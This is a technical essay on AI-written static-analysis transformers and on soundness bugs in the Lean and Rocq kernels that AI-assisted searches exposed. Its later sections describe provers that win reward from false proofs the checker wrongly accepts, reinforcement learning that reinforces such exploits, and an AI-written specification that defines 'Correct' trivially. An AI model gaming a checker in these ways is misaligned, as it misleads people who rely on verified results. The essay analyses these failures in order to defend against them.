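2. A program checks each candidate for errors such as missing brackets, undefined names and sums of incompatible types. A second model tries to repair any errors, and the system discards candidates that it can't repair within a set number of attempts.
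3. ProveSound, a checker built on the solver Z3, tests the soundness condition over all abstract elements. It either proves the candidate sound or returns a counterexample.
4. If no candidate is sound, the system calculates how badly each one fails. The next prompt includes the best candidate so far, its score and its counterexamples.

One test case was HardSigmoid, an activation function that had no published DeepPoly transformer with a soundness guarantee for all inputs. HardSigmoid is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line as (x+3)/6, and stays at 1 from x = 3. The difficult case is an input range from l to u that extends beyond both bends. The model Llama 4 Maverick proposed the straight line from 0 at x = l to 1 at x = u as both the lower bound L and the upper bound U. For l = −4 and u = 4, this line is x/8 + 1/2.

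| x | HardSigmoid | Proposed line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.125 | Lower bound too high by 0.125 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.375 | Lower bound too high by 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.625 | Upper bound too low by 0.042 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | Upper bound too low by 0.125 |

The cost function weights each error more heavily where the activation function is steeper, then takes the largest weighted error. For this range the result is about 0.014. Two other counterexamples, with ranges [−5, 4] and [−5, 5], give 0.023 and 0.019, so the candidate's cost is 0.023, the largest of the three.

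A sound transformer needs two different lines. For the range [−4, 4], (x+3)/7 is always at or below HardSigmoid, and (x+4)/7 is always at or above it. Another candidate used the same lines for that range but failed for ranges that contain −3 and end below 3. It multiplied by the range's lower endpoint once too often, so for the range [−4, 2] its upper bound at x = 1.5 was −5/18, while the true value is 0.75. ProveSound's counterexample exposed the mistake.

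The cost only guides the search. The system calculates it from a sample of values, so a low cost does not prove that a candidate is sound, and only ProveSound can accept one. Gu and colleagues also prove that the search must reach a sound transformer if every round lowers the cost by more than a fixed amount. With this amount set to 0.0001, a search that starts from a cost of 0.023 needs at most 230 successful rounds. But a language model may fail to make progress, so the system gives up after a set number of attempts.

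*SAIL*, the version published in 2026, then returns a sound but imprecise fallback. For HardSigmoid on an input range that extends beyond both bends, the fallback only bounds the output between 0 and 1. Gu and colleagues report that SAIL never needed a fallback in their experiments.

### How good the transformers were

GPT-5 wrote a sound HardSigmoid transformer without using counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more feedback and repairs. All four models are now old. Gu and colleagues ran each task several times and reported the best run, so their results are weak evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds.

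They then used GPT-5's transformers to verify image classifiers, and measured the share of correctly classified images for which the analyser could prove that the label would stay the same when pixels changed. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every pixel could change by up to 0.005. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, one pixel could change by up to 0.8.

| Images and network | Activation function | AI-written transformer | Handcrafted transformer |
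|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 neurons | ReLU | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | HardTanh | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | HardTanh | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | HardSigmoid | 100% | None available |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 50 | HardSigmoid | 20.6% | None available |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 100 | HardSwish | 11.5% | None available |

The AI-written transformers gave the same results as the handcrafted ones wherever those existed. Gu and colleagues explain that GPT-5 had written the same transformers in a different form. The matching results are good evidence that the transformers are of high quality, but weak evidence that GPT-5 invented them, because the originals may have been in its training data. The new transformers have no handcrafted versions to compare with, so a low percentage could be due to the transformer or to a network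 whose labels really are unstable. A low percentage means that the analyser proves less, not that it proves something false.

Gu and colleagues also tested Llama 4 Maverick with parts of the system removed. With the full system, the model produced sound transformers within a few rounds. Without the cost function, it still wrote valid ConstraintFlow code, but most of its transformers were unsound. When they removed the repair step as well, much of the code was invalid.

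### A mistake in a check by hand

Z3 can't directly handle the exponentials and similar functions in GELU, ELU and the ordinary sigmoid, so ProveSound couldn't check GPT-5's transformers for these activation functions. Gu and colleagues checked them by hand.

Their 2025 description of the GELU transformer wrongly calls GELU monotonic, meaning that the output never falls as the input rises, and takes the bounds l and u from the two ends of the input range. GELU actually dips below zero and then rises. It is about −0.05 at x = −2 and about 0.84 at x = 1, so the endpoints of the range [−2, 1] give bounds of [−0.05, 0.84]. These bounds miss the output at x = −0.75, which is about −0.17.

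This is the squaring mistake again, and a transformer built to this description is unsound. Its linear bounds cover the whole curve, so the effect on a verdict depends on how the analyser uses the numerical bounds. The results for GELU networks, which include several scores of 100 percent, therefore need another check. The people involved were experts in the field, and the mistake occurred in the part of the work that no program checked. SAIL's GELU and ELU transformers also rely on checks by hand.

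### Search without a language model

Kalita and colleagues' tool, Amurth, could write transformers before language models could. Given the meaning of an operation, an abstract domain, and a language for writing the transformer, it returns a sound transformer such that no other sound transformer in the language is strictly more precise. Gu and colleagues note that Amurth may never finish, though their own method does not guarantee this precision. *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains* (2024), which extends Amurth to combinations of domains, points out that several transformers can be maximally precise without being comparable to each other, so even with the guarantee there may be no single best one.

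Peng and colleagues used random search. Their tool, NiceToMeetYou, makes random changes to candidate transformers, keeps promising ones and checks soundness with an SMT solver. It builds a precise transformer by combining simple ones. For squaring, three simple rules are enough:

- For any range [l, u], the result is between 0 and the larger of l² and u².
- If l ≥ 0, the result is between l² and u². Otherwise, this rule gives no information.
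- If u ≤ 0, the result is between u² and l². Otherwise, this rule gives no information.

The combined transformer applies all three rules and keeps only the values that are in every resulting interval. For [2, 3], the first rule gives [0, 9] and the second gives [4, 9], so the result is [4, 9]. For [−2, 1], only the first rule gives a bound, so the result is [0, 4]. If each rule is sound, every interval contains the true value, so the combination is sound too. The search rewards new rules that are precise where the existing ones are not.

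Peng and colleagues tested the tool on 39 LLVM instructions and three domains. It proved every resulting transformer sound, and 17 percent were more precise than LLVM's own, which developers had refined for 20 years. Such tools could also supply transformers that LLVM lacks. LLVM has them for only 30 of 1,713 special instructions for x86-64 processors, and for the rest it assumes that the result could be anything.

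### Can AI invent the domain too?

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, people chose the abstract domain, the ConstraintFlow language and the checker, and supplied some of the ideas. The prompt for DeepPoly listed ready-made functions, including x(x+3)/6, the curved middle part of HardSwish, and a formula for the slope of a line through two points on that curve. GPT-5 still had to combine these functions correctly.

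Amurth and NiceToMeetYou also take the domain as an input. Earlier research went further without language models. *Learning a Static Analyzer from Data* (2016) learned an analyser's rules from a collection of programs, then searched for programs on which the rules gave wrong results and used those programs to refine the rules. This removes the mistakes the search finds but does not prove that none are left. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Linear Constraints* (2008) argued that writing analysers by hand is tedious and error-prone, and presented methods for generating numerical domains automatically. Its experiments were small. One attraction was that people would have to write, test and perhaps formally prove only the generating procedure, however many domains it produced.

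An invented domain needs more checks than an invented transformer because it also contains rules for merging two descriptions where branches of a program meet, for comparing descriptions, and for jumping to a safe bound in loops. Each rule has its own soundness condition. For example, merging [0, 1] and [5, 6] must give a description that covers both.

The definition of γ is a greater danger, because every soundness condition depends on it. If a system defined γ(z) as the empty set for every z, any transformer would satisfy F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)), since there would be no states whose results it could miss. A checker can prevent this by requiring the first description to cover every state the program can start in. The final description must also mean what readers think it means. If the analyser prints [1, 4] but γ([1, 4]) includes 0, the proof is valid but the reader is still misled. When AI invents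 a domain, someone has to examine γ or prove a theorem about the analyser's verdicts that doesn't mention γ.

### Models that act as the analyser

In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked language models to carry out the analysis themselves. They gave the models 22 small C programs from a verification competition and told them to work out a range for every variable at every point. The models either worked through the program piece by piece or wrote an equation for each point in the program and then solved the equations step by step. The verifier UAutomizer checked the ranges.

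With the piece-by-piece procedure, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave sound ranges at every point in 20 of the 22 programs, and GPT-4o did so in 13. GPT-4o was right at 13 of 14 points in a program called `gauss_sum`, but a single wrong range can make a faulty program look safe.

The models usually wrote correct equations and then made mistakes in solving them. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper later appeared as *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters*, describe several patterns:

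- The models forgot operations, especially the jump to a safe bound in long loops. In a milder case, Gemini applied the test i ≤ 9 to the range [0, 0] and got [0, 9], which is imprecise but sound.
- They applied steps in the wrong order. In a program with six nested loops, DeepSeek's R1 applied the effect of some statements before reaching them.
- They skipped to a final answer that the prescribed steps would not have produced.

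Two reasoning models did better on some of the harder programs, but not reliably. On the program with six nested loops, R1 gave sound ranges at 31 of 33 points with the equations but at only 8 with the other procedure.

These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but later evidence points to the same weakness. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues) tested 14 models on 500 C verification tasks. Most models reliably recognised true properties, but their ability to detect violations, which a sound verifier must never miss, varied widely and fell sharply as programs got longer.

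A model's ranges are safe to use if a sound tool checks them, as UAutomizer did in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. The tool treats the ranges as proposed invariants, so a wrong one only wastes time.

Another safe arrangement is to let the model control only precision. *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis* (Wei, Zhang and Urban) proposes an analyser in which a model decides which run-time values share a description. Grouping too many values together makes the result imprecise, but the analysis stays sound whatever the model decides. *ABSINT-AI* (Wang et al., 2025) also combines a language model with an abstract interpreter, and reports up to 70 percent fewer false alarms, with a guarantee that the analyser never misses a bug.

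### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A sound transformer can still give a false guarantee about a network as it runs on a computer. Gu and colleagues define soundness for operations on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every operation.

A tiny network might add 16,777,216 to its input x, subtract 16,777,216, and output label A if the result is above 0.5 and label B otherwise. In real arithmetic the result is x, so an analyser can correctly prove that the network outputs A for every x from 0.8 to 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, the result is 0, and the network outputs B for all of these inputs.

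Few networks contain such an extreme step. But small rounding errors can add up over many layers and change the label when two labels have almost equal scores. The order of the additions also affects the result. If the computer first computes 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 and then adds x, the result is x and the network chooses A. A guarantee for the running network has to cover every order the hardware might use.

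The analyser's own arithmetic also rounds. If it stores the range from 2/3 to 4/3 with two decimal places, rounding to the nearest value gives [0.67, 1.33], which excludes both original endpoints. The analyser should instead round the lower end down and the upper end up, which gives [0.66, 1.34].

Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the analyser's own calculation, but not for those inside the network. To cover the network's errors, F in the soundness condition must be the operation that the computer performs, including its rounding, and the transformer must widen its ranges to match. The new ranges may be so wide that the analyser can no longer prove anything about borderline images. ProveSound's check on HardSigmoid treats the numbers as exact, so it doesn't show that the transformer accounts for the network's rounding, whether a person or a model wrote the transformer.

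### Three kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | When the check runs | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of each transformer | Once per transformer | The checker, the definition of γ, and the rest of the analyser |
| Proof of the whole analyser | Once per version | The proof assistant's kernel, the theorem's statement, and the model of the programming language |
| Certificate for each result | Once per analysed program | The certificate checker and the model of the programming language |

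The first safeguard is ProveSound, which depends on the SMT solver Z3. SMT solvers sometimes wrongly return "unsatisfiable". Such a mistake is more serious here than for a loop invariant, because the analyser would keep using the faulty transformer on every later network. Gu and colleagues suggest that SAIL could use checkers written in Lean or Rocq instead.

A proof of the whole analyser covers more. Verasco, an analyser for C programs, has such a soundness proof in Coq. In *Abstract Interpreters*, Michelland, Zakowski and Gonnord aim to make these proofs easier to reuse by providing building blocks for control flow that they prove correct once. A designer who assembles an analyser from these blocks has less to prove.

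AI can also write this kind of proof. Wu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust*, verified a version of Polonius, an analysis that the Rust compiler is due to adopt. Polonius rejects programs that might use a reference to memory that is no longer valid. In one of their examples, the program creates a reference `r` to the contents of `v`. It then gives `v` new contents, which frees the old memory, and reads through `r`.

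Wu and colleagues treat Polonius as an abstract interpreter. Its domain records which places each reference may have borrowed, and the analyser raises an error if the program uses one of those places in a way that conflicts with the reference. The researchers designed the domain and wrote about 100 pages of proof on paper. An AI agent then produced the Rocq proofs under their guidance, using the paper proofs as an outline.

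Here people invented the abstraction and AI wrote the detailed proof, the reverse of Gu and colleagues' arrangement. The theorem states that a program accepted by the analyser never uses an invalid reference, so the domain and its γ appear only in the proof. If an AI system redesigned the domain and still proved the same theorem, users would have the same protection and nobody would need to examine the new γ.

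The theorem covers only a core part of Rust without closures, traits or unsafe code, and it assumes that other parts of the compiler have already checked types, initialisation and moved values. It also applies only to Wu and colleagues' own implementation. They compared its behaviour with the official Polonius's in extensive tests, but those tests don't prove that the official code is correct.

If each result comes with a certificate that can be checked, nothing needs to be proved about the analyser. When an analyser finishes, its descriptions form a list of invariants, which can serve as the certificate. In the squaring example, the certificate would include the invariant y ≥ 1 after `y := x * x`. A solver searching for an x between −2 and 1 with x² < 1 would find x = 0 and reject the certificate. The faulty transformer would then leave the user without a proof instead of hiding a bug.

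This approach requires an extra check for every program, and the solver may not finish some of these checks. Some tools avoid solver queries by using an abstract interpreter as the checker. *Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2026) does this for programs with several threads. The checker's transformers then have to be sound, and they should not come from the analyser that produced the certificate. If both tools square [−2, 1] and get [1, 4] instead of [0, 4], the checker will confirm the mistake.

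## Do proof checkers withstand proofs found by machine search?

Proof checkers usually reject invalid proofs found by machine search, but the source of a proof still matters because a search can trigger kernel errors that ordinary proofs never do. In 2026, people working with AI systems found several ways to make Lean's official kernel accept false theorems. One false proof also passed an outdated version of a second kernel, and another relied on an error that both kernels contained.

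The argument for ignoring a proof's source holds only if the kernel is correct. Nobody has proved this of Lean's official kernel, so confidence in it also rests on experience. In a presentation, Lean's developers reported more than 270,000 formalised theorems from over 750 contributors. This is good evidence of how the kernel handles the kinds of proofs that mathematicians and their tools produce, but much weaker evidence of how it handles inputs no mathematician would think of writing.

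### Errors in Lean

The first case involved a fault outside the kernel, in Lean's front end, which turns a user's script into terms for the kernel. In versions before 4.20.0, this fault let a search tactic report success when the kernel had accepted no finished theorem. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 results mentioned earlier depended on this fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify one as a solution from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and two as PutnamBench solutions by the model's 7-billion-parameter version. The kernel had not approved these proofs, so the mistake was counting them as proved.

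Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as managing memory, is another weak point because the official kernel uses it too. A post on kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a proof of correctness. A Claude agent ran more than 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime that affected every version of Lean up to then. Such an error doesn't necessarily lead to a false theorem, though a different one did in August.

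The kernel errors became public in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect people who checked untrusted proofs with Comparator.

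Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will eventually reach 1 from any starting number. Starting from 7, for example, the numbers rise as high as 52 and then fall to 1. Nobody had found an exception. The disproof had no unfinished steps, but it depended on a missing check in how the kernel handled certain data types.

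skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. According to Lean's notes for that version, this error could get a false proof past Comparator as well.

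Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. The developers describe five of them as fixes for soundness errors, including the two from July. Two of the five errors, including the one that allowed the Collatz disproof, also affected people who used Comparator without an additional kernel such as nanoda.

Version 4.33.1 followed eleven days later, after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, two through errors in the kernel and one through the runtime's memory management. Lean's notes for that version show that one repair needed a second change because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the faulty check. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault, found with GPT-5.6,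 but it was in compiled code that only `native_decide` trusts.

According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, all three of Selsam's errors require a deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who only compile their own work. None of the release notes reports that an established theorem turned out to be unproved.

These cases show what faults a determined search can find, but not how often an ordinary search runs into them. Selsam's models were testing the kernel adversarially, and nobody has published how many attempts they needed. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the clearest example of a system that benefited from a fault while working on ordinary problems, and that fault was in the front end.

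### Errors in Rocq

The termination check in Rocq's kernel has failed more than once. Rocq 9.1, released in September 2025, fixed a fault in the check that could lead to contradictions (Rocq, 2025). NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists another fault in the check, introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0.

A third error affected a different safeguard, one of the kernel's consistency checks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), a public vulnerability record from 24 August, Rocq versions up to 9.2.0 could leave this check off when it should have come back on. A user who queried the check's status would get the wrong answer, and the command that lists a theorem's assumptions gave no warning. No fix was available when OSV published the record. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, reported the problem to Fedora, a Linux distribution, which closed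 the report on 6 October with Rocq 9.3.0.

VulnCheck, a security company, describes another fault, in which the command that lists assumptions could omit an unsafe one and make a false theorem look fully proved. In this case, running the separate checker coqchk on the compiled file exposes the problem. Rocq's developers rate the risk as moderate for anyone who does not run coqchk.

OSV does not record who found the August error, so the error is not evidence of what AI systems can find. It does show that a kernel used for decades can still contain errors for a search to discover. The number of known errors is a poor way to compare Rocq with Lean, because it also depends on how hard people have looked.

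### One false proof, two kernels

Lean's developers had already argued that people should not rely on a single kernel. If one kernel accepts a proof that an independent kernel rejects, at least one of them is wrong, so running both can expose an error that running either one alone would not.

The Collatz disproof complicates this argument because it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Each kernel lacked a different check, and the disproof relied on both gaps. Jeremy Chen had reported the gap in nanoda, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean. The newest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

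Kumar believes this timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who helped review the fix to Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such errors had only recently become available.

The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two separate errors. That is reasonable as long as users keep both kernels up to date. But the need for two errors offers less protection than it seems to if a search can test its proofs on both kernels, because the search can discard every proof that either kernel rejects and keep looking for one that passes both.

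The August errors gave different results. The table compares them with the Collatz error.

| Error in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz disproof | Did not have this error, but an older version had another that let the disproof through | Had the same error |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built | No result reported |
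| Test of whether an expression counts as a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the error, according to Lean's developers |
| Memory management in the runtime | Unaffected | Written in Lean, so it depends on the same runtime |

In the third row, the false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda because both had the same bug. The lean4lean kernel would probably have caught it, even though it has more in common with the official kernel than nanoda does. Two kernels are therefore not always enough, and a more independent kernel can miss an error that a less independent one would catch.

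### Why kernels share mistakes

Two checkers have correlated errors if false proofs that pass the first are more likely than other false proofs to pass the second. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker accepts one in a million false proofs. If their errors are uncorrelated, about one false proof in a trillion passes both. If the second checker instead accepts a tenth of the false proofs that pass the first, one in ten million passes both, which is 100,000 times as many.

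Copied code is the simplest cause of shared errors. lean4lean is written in a different language from the official kernel, but Carneiro derived it directly from the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that it probably shares some of the same errors and is "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean inherited the Collatz error this way. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that began as a copy of nanoda, so agreement between those two adds little assurance.

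Kernels can also depend on the same software without sharing any code of their own. Lean's official kernel uses the GMP library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain errors that could, in rare cases, make Lean accept a wrong result. Some of Lean's official releases for Linux used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. A second kernel that used the same library could repeat the mistake, whereas a kernel with its own arithmetic would catch it.

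Two programmers can also misunderstand a rule in the same way independently, especially when the rule is complicated and its description is incomplete. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* states that nanoda takes a different approach from the official kernel, yet one of the August false proofs passed both. Kernels written by AI systems might be more alike than kernels written by people, since many programmers use the same few models. Nobody has yet measured this for Lean.

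### The Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests many kernels on the same valid and invalid proofs. It ranks kernels first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. Declining a test that a kernel does not support does not count as a mistake.

The site opened in January 2026. In February, Breitner (2026) reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the site had five kernels and that writing the tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean. By late November the site had 36 kernels, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language.

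| Result on the 97 invalid proofs, November 2026 | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Rejected all 97 | 15 |
| Accepted none, but declined or failed to finish some | 12 |
| Accepted at least one | 9 |

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected every invalid proof. Nine other checkers accepted at least one, and six of those made the same mistake on the same test. The six include `nanoclo` and `nanoclo-fortran`, as well as `metalean-slow` and `metalean-fast`, and the names suggest that each pair may have a common origin. The two `nanoclo` kernels share the error even though they are written in different programming languages.

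A perfect score is encouraging, but the tests can only cover mistakes that someone has thought of. The Arena had just 49 invalid proofs when it tested an earlier version of sonanoda. Shared tests can also make the remaining errors more alike across kernels, because if every author revises their kernel until it passes the same tests, the surviving errors will be in the places those tests miss.

The Arena has a related problem with its standard of correctness. Breitner noted that people writing new kernels have little to go on except the behaviour of the official one. In January, the Arena marked nanoda down for accepting a kind of declaration that the official kernel rejects. Breitner acknowledged that nobody could use this to prove a contradiction, but thought it best for the kernels to agree, and nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, added the missing check. Agreement was harmless in this case,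 but if the official kernel were wrong about a rule, the same process could spread its mistake to the others.

To reduce this risk, the Arena has a third group of 30 tests with no required answer. They cover unusual cases that do not seem to affect soundness, and the kernels often disagree on them.

Disagreement between checkers about a valid proof also needs investigation. Lean4lean rejected 7 of the 150 valid tests. One was a large file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. Of the other kernels, 27 accepted the file and eight declined it or did not finish. A user who saw only lean4lean's result might suspect the proof, although the checker is more likely to be at fault.

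Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to checking a proof several times. The official kernel takes the equivalent of 33.7 minutes of processor time to check all of mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest kernel in the Arena takes about one minute.

### How much should a kernel do?

Paulson responded to the Collatz disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, because people have found soundness errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. He objected that Lean's kernel does too much.

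Lean's kernel handles data type definitions itself. When a user defines binary trees, for example, the kernel checks the definition and generates the rules for proofs by induction on trees and for computing with them. If the code that does this is wrong, the kernel may accept a false theorem. The mistake behind the Collatz disproof was in this code. In Isabelle's most widely used logic, a separate program outside the kernel builds the trees from simpler objects and proves the induction rule as an ordinary theorem. If that program is wrong, the kernel rejects one of its steps and the user gets an error message.

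A smaller kernel makes proofs longer, which is a bigger problem for Lean than for Isabelle. Lean stores its proof terms, and they could become enormous if they spelled out every construction from basic principles. Built-in rules in the kernel keep them short. Isabelle avoids this problem because it normally stores no proofs. A system with both Isabelle's small kernel and Lean's choice of checkers would need longer stored proofs.

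Features that make a kernel faster also enlarge it. One of the August errors was in code that stored the results of earlier comparisons to avoid repeating them. Many of the older Coq errors were also in code written for speed.

Lean's developers have since added checks on the kernel's own work. Since version 4.33.1, the kernel has tested the rules it generates for each data type before anything uses them. A faulty rule now gets through only if this second piece of code also misses the mistake, though the kernel is no smaller. By default, the kernel also rejects whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. The developers say they set this limit to keep the kernel's arithmetic within the range where the underlying library has had plenty of use. Human authors' habits used to keep it mostly within that range.

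### Why the difficulty of a problem matters

A checker that is reliable enough for textbook exercises may not be reliable enough for famous open problems, because people see only the proofs it accepts. When valid proofs are rare, even a few false ones can make up a large share of the accepted proofs.

Suppose a system attempts many statements. Let π be the share that are provable, and let h be the share of those for which it finds a valid proof. Let ε be the share of the remaining statements for which the checker accepts a false proof. Valid proofs then make up πh of all attempts, and false ones make up (1−π)ε. The false share of accepted proofs is

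(1−π)ε / (πh + (1−π)ε).

The numbers in the following table are invented, because nobody knows ε for any real system.

| Provable (π) | Success rate (h) | False acceptance (ε) | Valid proofs per million attempts | False proofs per million attempts | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 | 0.1 | About 2 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.99 | About 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 100 | 990 | About 91% |

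The first two rows have the same ε. The statements in the second row are harder and less often provable, and that change alone raises the false share more than 40,000-fold. In the third row, ε is also higher, and most of the accepted proofs are false.

A checker normally gives the same verdict every time it receives the same proof, unlike a tired referee, who might make random mistakes. The error rate ε therefore depends on how often a particular search produces an input that the checker wrongly accepts. This rate can be very different for a mathematician and an AI system using the same kernel, so a proof's source matters even though it doesn't affect the kernel's verdict.

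More attempts usually raise ε. If each candidate proof has a chance δ of being a false one that the checker accepts, then k independent candidates give

ε = 1 − (1−δ)ᵏ,

which is close to kδ when kδ is small. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 candidates per statement, ε is about 10⁻³. Real candidates are not independent, since a model tends to repeat itself, and δ is zero for a model that never writes the kind of input that triggers an error. But Goedel-Prover's 25,600 attempts at a single problem show that large values of k are realistic.

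The formula also suggests which results deserve the most scrutiny. When a proof checker accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the result was suspicious from the start because the problem had resisted mathematicians for nearly a century. Someone traced the disproof to a kernel error within three days. An obscure lemma among thousands in an AI-written project would attract much less attention, although it is also more likely to be provable.

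### Training against a checker

Many provers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. If success means the checker accepted the proof, training also reinforces any false proof the checker wrongly accepts.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements that are false because they were mistranslated. They have no valid proofs, so legitimate attempts earn no reward. If an attempt happens to trigger an error in the checker and earns a reward, training makes similar attempts more likely, and some of them succeed on other statements. If the error lets the model prove a contradiction, the model can use it to prove every statement in the training set, including those that have valid proofs. Exploiting the error can then become the model's usual method, and ε can rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while the checker stays the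 same.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained in this way to find and use any loophole that increases their reward. The three DeepSeek-Prover-V2 results are consistent with this, but they do not show that training taught the model to rely on the fault. The model may have used a common tactic that happened to be faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available check to decide rewards during training, as well as to grade the finished model.

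Developers could detect errors in a proof checker by including known false statements, such as 0 = 1, in the training set. Any accepted proof of one reveals an error in the checker or the surrounding software, and the developers can stop training before the model learns to exploit it. This works best for errors that make every statement provable. An error that makes only certain kinds of false statement provable might never affect the ones in the training set.

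### Repairs and second checks

Repairing an error blocks the whole group of false proofs that depend on it. After the fix of 28 July, no search could use the missing check behind the Collatz disproof, however many attempts it made. AI-driven testing therefore helps as well as harms, because later provers cannot learn to use the errors that Hulin and Selsam reported, as long as their users install the update. People should also run old proofs that matter through the repaired kernel, because an update does not correct verdicts from earlier versions.

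Checking accepted proofs with a second kernel multiplies ε by the share of the first kernel's false acceptances that the second also accepts. In the last row of the table above, a second kernel that accepts 1 percent of them would reduce the false share from about 91 to about 9 percent. If it accepted half of them, the false share would still be about 83 percent. The choice of the second kernel therefore matters more than the number of kernels, and a port of the first is poorly suited to catching errors it may have copied.

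The second kernel is most useful if the prover has never trained against it. If a laboratory rewards only proofs that pass both kernels, training favours false proofs that pass both, and a search that can query both will also keep looking for such proofs. If the laboratory uses the second kernel only for final checks, the model may still learn to write false proofs that pass the first, but it is not trained to get them past the second. When the second kernel rejects a proof that the first accepted, the developers also learn that the first may have an error. Training the model further after every rejection would lose some of the benefit of keeping the second kernel separate, because its verdicts would then influence what the model learns.

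## What does a checked proof establish when AI also wrote the specification?

A checked proof establishes that the formal statement is true. If an AI system also wrote the statement, the proof can be valid and still show little about whether the program does what people wanted. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) points out that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the user expresses that intent in ordinary language.

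### Lemmas and definitions

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. Unless the checker has errors, this is true of anything that appears only in the proof, such as an invented lemma.

Definitions inside the statement are more dangerous. Suppose someone tells a model to specify and verify `sumLoop`, a function that runs the summing loop, and the model writes this in Lean, followed by a proof:

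```
def Correct (n s : Nat) : Prop := n ≤ s
theorem sumLoop_correct (n : Nat) : Correct n (sumLoop n)
```

The theorem is true, because the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is never less than n. But a function that returned n + 7 would also be "correct" in this sense. The kernel accepts the proof because it uses only the formal definition of `Correct`, not the word's usual meaning.

| What the AI system wrote | Possible result if it is wrong |
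|---|---|
| A lemma that appears only in the proof | The proof fails |
| A definition in the statement | A valid proof of a different property |
| An assumption in the statement | A valid proof that covers fewer cases, or none |
| The formal model of the program | A valid proof about a different program |

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post on a verification company's blog, gives an example of the last kind. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored close to 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

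### The summing loop with 32-bit numbers

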